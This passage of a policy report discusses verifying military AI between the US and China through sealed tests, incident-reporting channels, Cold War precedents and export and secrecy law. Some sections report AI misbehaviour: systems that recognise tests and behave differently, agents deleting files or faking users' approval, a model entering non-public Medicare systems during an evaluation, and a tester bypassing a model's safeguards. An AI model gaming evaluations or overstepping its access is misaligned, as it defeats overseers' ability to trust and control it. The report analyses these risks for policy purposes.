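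More importantly, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 1 percent of the tracks, or about 30, came from airliners with silent transponders, a perfect score would show only that the program misidentifies fewer than about 10 percent of such airliners. If the test included none, it would provide no evidence about the fault that caused the accident. In a war, an enemy would look for the conditions in which the program does worst, so an average over ordinary traffic would be even less informative.

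The two states would also need to record every official attempt at the test, though the host could practise privately as much as it likes. A program with an error rate of 0.1 percent passes the test about 5 percent of the time. If the host could submit it 20 times, with new tracks each time, and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be about 64 percent.

### What pass or fail gives away

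Even a one-word answer reveals something. Suppose a rival wants to know how far away the battery can recognise a certain aircraft, and knows only that the distance is between 0 and 400 kilometres. It could ask for a test at 200 kilometres, then at 100 or 300 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining interval. After ten answers it would know the distance to within about 0.4 kilometres. The negative guidance that American scientists gave France had the same weakness.

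The states can limit this by fixing all the tests beforehand, so that neither can use one answer to choose its next question. They can also release one overall result, which reveals a single yes-or-no fact, instead of separate results for 3,000 tracks, which could reveal up to 3,000. If both sides already expected the program to pass, the rival would learn very little from a pass about how the program works.

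A failure would reveal more, particularly if the test covered a narrow subject. The rival would learn, for example, that the battery had trouble with aircraft in heavy rain. A sensible host would therefore run similar tests in private first and fix what it found, which would be useful in itself. But if it then refused to take the official test, the rival could guess why. Song describes the same problem with cryptographic proofs, where an operator being unable to produce a proof may reveal something about the hidden computation.

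### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

A state could submit a good program for inspection and install a different one in its missile batteries. Comparing the programs' fingerprints would expose this, but only if inspectors could be sure that each battery reported the fingerprint of the software actually controlling it.

Inspectors could check a random sample of batteries. Suppose a state has 40 batteries and 10 of them run a different program. Inspectors who checked 5 would miss all 10 about 22 percent of the time, and inspectors who checked 10 would miss them about 3.5 percent of the time. Visiting the batteries would reveal where they are and how they are defended, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The host might instead bring the computers to a neutral building, but it could swap them on the way.

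Some researchers hope to check a state's claims by measuring its hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an NVIDIA H200 to explore whether the electric current entering a chip can confirm what kind of work the chip is doing. This might help in a data centre, but a military would be very unlikely to let a rival attach sensors to a missile battery.

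*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses building verification devices into drones and other military systems. If a device only reported on the system, the state that owned it could stop the reports and break its commitments at any time. A device that enforced the rules would give a stronger guarantee, but the idea is still speculative. A state might also see a foreign-designed restraint inside its own weapons as another kill switch.

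Software updates cause a similar problem even when the state is honest. Each update changes the fingerprint, so the old result no longer covers the program in use. A military that retrained its program every month would have to repeat the test every month, and the rival would learn a little more each time. Keeping the safety function separate would be easier. If a drone's recall receiver works independently of its AI, the state can prove that the receiver has not changed while still updating everything else.

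### Systems that recognise a test

A program may pass because it behaves differently when it is being tested. Its makers could design it to do this, as Volkswagen did with cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More advanced AI systems may also recognise a test without being designed to. In that case, 3,000 successes would be poor evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis.

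A simple radar classifier has no obvious reason to treat a recorded track differently from a live one. The worry that a system will behave differently in a test is greater for an AI agent that plans operations or advises commanders. The agent might notice that it had no contact with its usual network or that the events were too neat. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

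The testers could make the test more realistic by mixing their scenarios with recordings of real operations. The host would then have to bring some of its most sensitive data into the sealed room, so making the test more convincing would again increase the risk to the host.

### Control that depends on people

The battery's safety depends on its officer as well as its program. If the program mislabels 0.1 percent of airliners and the officer catches 70 percent of those mistakes, the battery will fire at about 0.03 percent of airliners. A sealed computer test can measure only the program's error rate. For the same reason, no software test could confirm that a state is following the Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

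Observers could instead watch crews handle simulated incidents, with some false labels mixed in. To show with 95 percent confidence that crews miss fewer than 5 percent of false labels, observers would need to see them catch about 60 in a row. Showing that crews miss fewer than 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 in a row. A computer might process 3,000 radar tracks in minutes, but a crew that faced 20 false labels a day would need 150 days.

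The host would probably send its best officers, who would know that foreigners were watching and would be working under peacetime orders. In a crisis, a commander could give them ten seconds instead of ninety, or tell them to accept every label the program produced, without changing the software that had passed the test.

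## Exchanging reports of military AI incidents and near misses

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst in Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. It looked like any other report, and commanders treated it as accurate.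 Military aircraft took off, and an armed team prepared to board. Officials then rechecked the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the armed team. One said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* observed that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic incident, but whether it would have led to war is one person's guess. The sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

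The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were unaware of the episode, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. That may have been true, since there is no public sign that Washington had told Beijing about it. When governments keep quiet, other people fill in the details. The column says the ship was carrying its cargo to Iran, but CNN did not specify a destination, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) pointed out.

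### What the United States could have told China

The table sets out a hypothetical report to Beijing. It follows CNN's account, except for the correction in the last row, which is invented.

| Field | What Washington could have written | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | US forces prepared to board one of your merchant ships and then cancelled the operation | That the United States was willing to board a Chinese ship |
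| Time and place | The ship's name, its position and the times | Where US forces were watching and how quickly they reacted |
| Intent | The operation was a mistake, and we plan no further action against the ship | Nothing technical |
| General cause | An analyst relied on a chatbot's false statement about the cargo | That analysts use chatbots for this work and can miss their errors |
| Data | The chatbot used public information and signals intelligence | That the United States had intercepted signals bearing on the ship |
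| System | The model's name, the question and the answer | Enough for Chinese testers to look for other questions that produce false answers |
| Detection | Officials rechecked the underlying intelligence | How late the check came |
| Correction | Intelligence reports must now state which parts AI produced | Little |

The event, time and intent would matter most in a crisis, and none of them requires technical explanation. The general cause and the correction could help China keep its own analysts from making the same mistake. The data and the name of the system would mainly help someone trying to deceive the chatbot, for example by planting false shipping records where it would find them.

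Despite the government's silence, much of this became public within a few months, including the use of signals intelligence, which is among the most sensitive items in the table. But an anonymous source cannot speak for the government, so China still has no official assurance that the operation was a mistake.

There is also an argument for having said nothing. If China had not noticed the aircraft, it would have learned from a report that American forces had almost boarded one of its ships, and it might have felt obliged to respond.

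### What the Cold War agreements required

Under the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give notice if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create the same risk. Urgent messages would go mainly over the hotline that the two governments had set up in 1963. Each government judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report, but either could ask the other about an unexplained event.

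The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent problem. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years and had sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. After a collision or other incident, each navy gave its information to the other country's naval attaché in its own capital. Officers from both navies met every year to review how the agreement was working. The agreement could not stop intentional collisions, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

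The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive contamination. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to promptly report the nature, time and place of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another state. The country must then send further information as it becomes available, including the cause, the weather and the steps it is taking to protect people.

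The convention makes reporting a nuclear weapon accident voluntary, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, have said they would report one. Both governments have therefore already accepted, in principle, that a military accident can be serious enough to tell a rival about.

None of these agreements, applied directly to AI, would have required a report about the Chinese ship, because no nuclear weapon was involved, the ship and the boarding team never met, and no harm crossed a border. The nearest equivalent is the 1971 duty to report unidentified objects detected by a warning system, because it applied to possible false alarms before anyone had been hurt.

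Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems in the CNAS report *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their international autonomous incidents agreement would mainly cover encounters at sea and in the air. It is meant to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far humans intended an autonomous system's actions.

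Such rules would be harder to write for drones than for warships. A captain who is puzzled by another ship can call its captain on the radio. A drone's behaviour depends on software that the other side cannot see and that its owner may change overnight. The two sides could still agree on how a drone must respond to a few standard signals, such as an order to keep its distance, and test that response after every update. Such an agreement would not have prevented the near miss with the Chinese ship, because the error began with a chatbot in an office and people would have carried out the boarding.

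### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have military hotlines and rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but American officials have often been unable to reach anyone on the Chinese side in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

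Better equipment would not have prevented these silences, which probably had different causes. In 2001, officials may have been unwilling to talk before their leaders had decided what to say. The refusals in 2022 and 2023 were a form of protest.

The two governments could acknowledge messages separately from replying to them. A duty officer might have to acknowledge every message within 15 minutes, without asking for political permission or commenting on its content. The governments could also practise by exchanging test messages, as the operators of the American–Soviet hotline did every hour. If acknowledgements normally took two minutes and suddenly stopped during a dispute, both sides would at least know that the silence was deliberate.

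Some signs suggest that Beijing now wants more dependable contacts. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw potential in designated communication protocols but expected mistrust to be an obstacle.

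### What would count as an incident

The two governments agreed in late September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government's statement defines an incident. The original American proposal, made two days after CNN's story, was for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Huxiu column links the proposal to the near miss because of the dates, but neither government has made that connection, and the two countries had already planned talks on AI safety when the story appeared.

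States would need some threshold for which incidents to report. The Huxiu column cites a British research centre that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. In some cases, agents deleted files or faked a user's approval, and most cases did no serious harm. A duty officer who received ten such reports a day might overlook a serious one.

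The column, drawing on American press reports, says the proposed threshold would cover cases such as a rogue AI causing destruction, an attack on critical infrastructure, or an incident involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A broad phrase like "national security" leaves much more room for argument. Schuler mentions that Anthropic had recently stopped a user linked to Iran from using its Claude models to build targeting material on the US Navy. If the models had been Chinese, Washington would probably have wanted a warning from Beijing. But the models had not malfunctioned, so Beijing could have called the incident ordinary espionage by a third country.

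EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to give quick notice of a serious incident involving its own models. This works for the Chinese ship if the chatbot was American, but it works less well for open-weight models. If another country's navy put a modified Chinese model in its drones, Beijing might first learn of a malfunction from the news.

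A narrower trigger for reporting could be easier to apply to military incidents. Each state might have to notify the other when it discovers that an AI error has led its forces to move or fire against the other side. The Chinese ship incident would qualify because aircraft had taken off. So would the downing of the airliner in the air-defence example, if the airliner belonged to the other state. If an analyst had caught the chatbot's mistake at his desk, the state would have had nothing to report. The rule would miss some serious failures, such as an AI adviser that wrongly recommends an attack and is overruled just in time, but it depends on events that the other side can sometimes observe.

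### Who decides, and how fast

A state that decides whether to report its own incidents can stay silent whenever a report would be awkward, but letting the other state decide would allow it to demand an explanation of every failure it hears about. The Huxiu columnist argues that if one side set the channel's definitions, it could use the channel to pressure the other whenever it liked, rather than to communicate. According to EconoTimes's summary of Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

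One compromise, modeled on the 1971 agreement, is for the two governments to write a short list of incidents that each must report and to let either side ask about anything else. A right to ask is especially useful with AI because the state that made the error may not know about it yet. American commanders still believed the false report while the aircraft were in the air, so they could not have warned China of the mistake. But if Beijing had noticed the aircraft, it could have asked what they were doing. If the Americans had replied that they suspected a nuclear cargo, China could have offered the ship's documents. The Americans might have dismissed these as forgeries, or they might have rechecked their own intelligence sooner. They might also have refused to explain, for fear of losing surprise.

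Even a fast channel between governments can rarely prevent the first shot. The officer in the air-defence example had ninety seconds, and no message between governments would have reached him in time. But a channel can affect what the other side does next. Governments should therefore send the first message within minutes of discovering the error, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

### Whether the channel covers military systems

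Neither government has said whether the new channel covers military AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States, and the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. EconoTimes noted that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what should follow an alert. A Treasury official might not know about a classified operation in the Middle East. The separate memorandum on military crisis communication could cover a ship boarding, but the officers using it might see no reason to mention a chatbot.

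Both arrangements could therefore miss the same incident. The simplest remedy would be to add a standard line to every military crisis message stating whether AI contributed to the event, and to copy the message to the people who run the AI channel. This would take little effort, and "unknown" would be an acceptable answer at first.

Bessent's wording may also exclude some weapons. "SI models" suggests large general-purpose models like the chatbot, so the term might not cover a small program that classifies radar tracks, even though such a program could cause an airliner to be shot down.

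### Urgent warnings and reports for learning

A warning meant to prevent retaliation needs very different contents from a report meant to prevent the next accident. The sender of a warning might say only that its drone crossed the border by mistake, that it has ordered the drone home, and that it will call again in 20 minutes. The warning should reach a duty officer who can alert the receiving country's leaders. If the sender waited for engineers to find the cause, the warning would arrive too late.

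A report meant to help other states learn from an incident can wait months, until the state has corrected the fault in all its own weapons. It need not name the unit or place, and it is better sent to engineers than to diplomats. In the case of the Chinese ship, the report might explain that a chatbot had reached a firm conclusion from incomplete cargo records, and that a familiar layout had made the analyst's report more believable. This would be useful to any intelligence service that uses chatbots.

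In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation suggests sending reports of AI incidents and near misses through technical research channels, so that researchers can compare how systems fail and find where they need new tests. He has civilian models in mind, such as one that produces malicious code, and thinks this work requires technical competence but no trust or political alignment. That is plausible for a civilian model that both sides can examine, but a state receiving a report about a missile battery would have to trust the sender's description of a system it may never see.

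Civil aviation shows why these reports should include near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes from American pilots and air-traffic controllers, and removed identifying details before sharing them. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the reports reveal dangerous patterns before people die. Two rival militaries have no such intermediary, though a neutral country could perhaps remove the identifying details. Neither government's statement about the new channel mentions near misses.

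Near misses would fit better in the reports for learning than in the urgent warnings. An urgent report of a failure that harmed nobody could start the dispute it was meant to prevent. The same failure would cause less anger if it were reported a year later in a list of ten anonymous cases.

### Reasons to hide, delay or lie

Suppose a government expects that reporting an incident will cost it R, in embarrassment and revealed weaknesses. If it hides the incident, there is a chance d that the truth will come out anyway, and the government will then pay a larger cost, P. Reporting is the cheaper choice if:

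R < d × P

If R is 10 and P is 30, both invented figures, the government should report when the chance of exposure is above one in three. An operation that involves aircraft, a boarding team and several commands is hard to keep secret, and four people eventually talked to CNN about this one. A software fault that only five engineers know about is much easier to hide. Governments therefore have the weakest incentive to report the little-known faults that another military would find hardest to discover by itself. The two sides could lower R by agreeing not to publicise each other's reports or use them as grounds for sanctions.

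An analyst who missed an AI system's error, or a commander who acted on it, may also have good reasons to hide it from their superiors. A government cannot share what its own officers conceal, so protecting people who report mistakes, as American aviation does, matters as much as any treaty.

A government that reports an incident may still lie about it, and the most tempting lie is to blame the AI for something its leaders ordered. Suppose a drone crosses a border in a crisis, and the other side considers an accident and a deliberate probe equally likely. Suppose also that the drone's owner always admits a real accident and falsely claims one after 80 percent of deliberate probes. The owner's claim of an accident then raises the chance that the crossing was accidental from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. If the drone also turns back at once, which might happen after 95 percent of accidents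 and 10 percent of probes, the chance rises to about 92 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an urgent warning should come with an action that the other side can see.

Reports shared for learning allow different kinds of deceit. A state could invent a cause for an incident to make its rival waste time or change a program that works well. The rival can partly protect itself by checking its own systems for the reported fault before changing anything. For example, if it reads that radar programs rely too much on transponders, it can test its own program on airliners whose transponders are silent. If the report is false, the rival loses a few days' work.

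Immediately after an incident, a state could send its rival a digital fingerprint of each log file without the file itself, which would make some lies harder to tell. If the state later released some of the files, the rival could check whether anyone had altered them since. The state could still choose which files to release, and the rival could not tell from the fingerprints whether the logs were genuine to begin with.

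### The Medicare case

Governments can be left uninformed of an AI incident even when no military secrets or hostility are involved. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

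Notice took about three months even though Australia is a close American ally and OpenAI was not its military rival. The comparison with rival militaries is imperfect, since a company was reporting to a government and had its own reputation and legal position to consider. A military that feared retaliation might give notice much sooner, because a delay could get people killed.

The case is most relevant to how governments learn of incidents, which they must do before they can use the channel. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, American officials could not have warned Beijing until they had found out themselves, and OpenAI would probably have known first. Likewise, a company that supplies a general-purpose model to an army would probably learn of a fault before its government did. RAND noted that China's AI regulations already require some incident reporting. For a channel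 between the two capitals to work, both countries would need to require companies and military units to report incidents within hours. Otherwise, duty officers could learn about an incident three months late, even if they answered every message within two minutes.

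## Export controls and secrecy law

A government that wants to share a safety method or an incident report needs a lawful way to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, the State Department controls exports of weapons and knowledge about them, and the agencies that classify information decide who may see it. China has counterparts to all three systems. Neither country has a general exception for knowledge that prevents accidents, so what a person may share depends mainly on whether it is already public, who would receive it and whether it concerns a weapon.

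### Civilian technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical information with possible military uses. The EAR do not apply to unclassified information that anyone can obtain and pass on. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a researcher can meet this standard by posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at an open conference. She may also send a draft to a foreign co-author if she intends to publish it.

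Unpublished results are exempt too if the researchers intend to publish them and they come from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exemption ends if a researcher or company decides to keep the result private. LBNL, a national laboratory in California, warns its staff that accepting limits on the citizenship of a research team also ends the exemption. A university might therefore be free to explain a training method in Beijing when a company that had kept the same method private was not.

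Even when the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply, a licence may be unnecessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the technologies it controls, and the list has no entry written specifically for alignment methods. An unlisted method can usually be sent to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Several Chinese universities with military ties are on the Entity List, and sending them anything the EAR cover generally requires a licence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays, through 10 January 2027, a rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates of some listed organisations.

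An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If an American in Boston gives controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent US resident, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. A conversation can count as giving someone the technology or source code under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*.

Other rules restrict what Americans do, whatever technology they use. They need a licence to support military-intelligence organisations in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "support" to include some dealings in items outside the EAR. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the bureau proposed extending this restriction to a wider range of military and intelligence users.

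The list briefly included the weights of some advanced AI models. The Biden administration added them in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until 19 November 2026, in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes the entry for model weights. A future control on weights might face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

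The November rule also affects where the two countries could hold joint tests. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, whereas Google's sealed test needed only one chip. But exporting advanced chips to Singapore, a plausible neutral site, now also requires a licence, with an exception for American companies.

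### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

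The dispute began when a tester bypassed Fable's safeguards. The administration thought this could help someone build a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. It had often sent such letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Two weeks later Commerce let named partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

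Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users see only the model's answers, so nobody has released the underlying technology to them. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The article also calls it odd that Commerce restricted every foreigner under a rule about military intelligence in certain countries. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

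Whether access to a model counts as an export matters most for safety tools that depend on a particular model. Suppose American and Chinese engineers wanted to test Fable for deception together. If access is an export, the Commerce Department could stop the session with a letter, even if the Chinese engineers only typed questions. If only weights and source code are exports, the session could go ahead, but the Americans might still need a licence to hand over an interpretability tool that contained part of the model.

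The model's answers could also violate export controls. Just Security warns that leading models can probably generate technical information that export and arms rules cover. If a Chinese tester got a model to explain how to build a missile part, the tester would have found a flaw but might also have received an illegal export. Testing an open-weight model would avoid much of the uncertainty about access, because the EAR do not cover most published software.

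The government now has a voluntary framework for examining leading models before release, but it had not published the framework by October. That month, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". A company planning a joint test with China would be wise to consult the Commerce Department first, even if its lawyers thought it needed no licence.

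### Weapons and classified information

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are much stricter. They cover technical data, which includes the information needed to design, build, operate, test or repair a weapon. They also cover defence services, which means an American helping or training a foreigner to do these things. The United States has had an arms embargo on China since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for exports there.

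The ITAR exclude public-domain information, but more narrowly than the EAR do. For example, presenting information at an open conference puts it in the public domain only if the conference is in the United States. More importantly, a defence service can need approval even if it uses only public information. An American who used only published papers to help Chinese engineers correct a missile battery's radar program would still need the State Department's permission.

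The National Disclosure Policy allows officials to give classified military information to another government only if doing so is consistent with American foreign policy and military security, the benefit to the United States at least equals the information's value, and the recipient will protect it about as well as the United States would. An interagency committee can grant exceptions. China would struggle to meet the condition on protection, since its military is one of those from which the United States most wants to keep such information.

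Congress has also limited what American officers may show their Chinese counterparts. A 1999 law bars the Defense Department from authorising contacts that would create a national security risk by inappropriately exposing the Chinese military to certain advanced capabilities, including reconnaissance and nuclear operations. Talks about principles could probably comply with this law, but a visit to an AI-enabled missile battery might not.

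### Four examples under American law

A public paper on alignment is the easiest case. Suppose a researcher writes about how to stop programs from relying on misleading signals, such as a silent transponder. Once she posts the paper, anyone in China may read it, including the army. She must leave out technical data about real weapons, and if she works under a government contract, she may need the agency's approval before publishing.

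If she presents the same method at a private workshop for Chinese academics, she needs no licence to repeat what is in the paper. If she also explains unpublished code, the EAR may apply, and she should check whether anyone there belongs to a listed organisation. Most such workshops would probably need no licence. But if an officer asked how to use the method in his missile battery, helping him could count as a defence service. She would need a legal opinion on less obvious cases, such as a question from a university team that also works for the Chinese navy.

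Test results from a weapon system are much harder to share. A company would need a licence to give a Chinese counterpart an air-defence battery's error rates, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse it. The figures would probably also be classified, so officials would need approval to disclose them. It is less clear whether anyone could lawfully report only that the battery had passed. The ITAR do not cover general descriptions of weapons, but the military might still classify the result. The two countries would need legal advice before attempting a sealed test, and before Americans helped design tests for a Chinese battery, because that help could be a defence service.

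The last example is a report of a classified near miss, such as the one involving the Chinese ship. A first message saying that the operation was a mistake might contain no secrets, or officials could write an unclassified version. Intelligence officials would have to approve the release of details from intercepted signals. A leak does not declassify information, so an official still could not freely confirm what CNN's story revealed.

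The executive order on classification lets an agency head disclose classified information in an emergency to people not normally eligible to see it. This might cover a call to Beijing while American aircraft were approaching the ship, though officials would want a legal opinion first. The provision would be much harder to use for a report on the cause months later. The chatbot's maker could warn other customers about a general weakness but could not reveal the classified details of how a military unit discovered it.

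### The Chinese rules

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military products, nuclear items and technology with both civilian and military uses. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so it can work much like the American deemed-export rule. The government can also require a licence for an unlisted item that may endanger national security. Only organisations with state approval may export military products.

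A separate Chinese catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 China added some AI technologies to it, including systems that recommend content and some that interact with people through speech. Technical cooperation can count as an export. To export a restricted technology, a Chinese company must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a licence after signing the contract. Its engineers might therefore need permission before discussing the details of a joint safety project.

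The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers subjects including defence, diplomacy, and science and technology. An office must get official approval before giving a state secret to foreigners. The revision also requires offices to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers other documents and data related to national security. These categories are so broad that a Chinese researcher may not know whether she can safely share a list of a model's failures, and she could go to prison if she makes a mistake.

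Chinese scientists publish a great deal of AI research despite these rules. The Export Control Law has no general exclusion for published work like the one in the EAR, but rules on particular technologies sometimes include one. The table shows whose approval each of the four items would probably need to be sent in each direction.

| Item | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Public paper | Usually nobody's | The researcher's institution, which checks for secrets |
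| Private workshop | Nobody's, Commerce's or State's, depending on who attends and what they discuss | The institution's, and the commerce authorities' if the technology is on the catalogue |
| Weapon test results | State's, and that of disclosure officials if the results are classified | Military export and secrecy authorities' |
| Classified near miss | The agency that classified the information, and disclosure officials' | The office that holds the secret, and secrecy authorities' |

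### How the law restrained nuclear safety help

American officials who wanted to share nuclear safety technology had to follow an even stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has classified it. The government may share it with another country only as the Act allows. A full explanation of an advanced coded lock could reveal such information.

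Officials found some ways to share information within the Atomic Energy Act. McNaughton's 1962 speech included only what the government was willing to make public. The negative guidance to France was less clearly legal, since a lawyer could argue that confirming a correct guess discloses a secret. In October 1994, Congress amended the Act to let the government share some weapons information when necessary to account for nuclear weapons and materials or verify a treaty. The United States and Russia signed their warhead safety agreement two months later, but their scientists still shared only unclassified information.

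The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a separate obstacle to giving Pakistan coded locks, because Article I forbids helping countries like Pakistan "in any way" to acquire nuclear weapons. Fitting an advanced lock might mean redesigning part of a warhead and could make the weapon easier to deploy, so the treaty was a concern even though Pakistan already had its weapons and a lock would make them harder to misuse. The United States could still help Pakistan by training guards, which did not raise the same problem.

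No comparable treaty prohibits states from helping each other with military AI, and information about an AI weapon is not automatically secret. AI in nuclear forces is a partial exception, because the Atomic Energy Act protects some information about how the United States would use its nuclear weapons. For other systems, the arms embargo is probably the main legal barrier. The law behind it lets the president lift the suspension of arms licences by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

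### Possible remedies

Under current rules, whether knowledge can be shared does not depend on how much it would improve safety or capability. OpenAI could publish its preference training methods, which made its models much more useful, but an American engineer may not privately advise the Chinese military on how to make its drones turn back when ordered.

One option is a narrow exemption in which the State and Commerce Departments list a few safety functions, such as separate recall receivers, that Americans may discuss with Chinese engineers. Everyone would know the limits beforehand. But because nobody would review each conversation, the exemption would have to explicitly exclude sensitive details, such as the design of the receiver's radio link.

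A general licence would give the government more control. It would approve a class of exchanges in advance, perhaps limited to named participants and a fixed subject, with a record of every meeting. Commerce did something similar in June when it let named partners use Mythos 5. The government could withdraw the licence quickly if the exchange went badly, but that possibility might make Chinese participants reluctant to rely on it.

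Neither of these would change Chinese law. An intergovernmental agreement could commit both countries to authorise the same exchange, protect what they received and not pass it on. That makes it the best remedy for sharing sealed tests or other evidence about working weapons. It would take longer to negotiate, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise not to exploit its weaknesses.

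Declassification requires no agreement with China and works well for sharing general lessons from old incidents. But once information is public, a state cannot take it back, and every other country and armed group can read it.

Lawyers and disclosure officials could approve standard wording for urgent warnings before a crisis. A duty officer could then send "our aircraft approached your ship by mistake and have turned back" without waiting for clearance.

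## Who goes first and in what order

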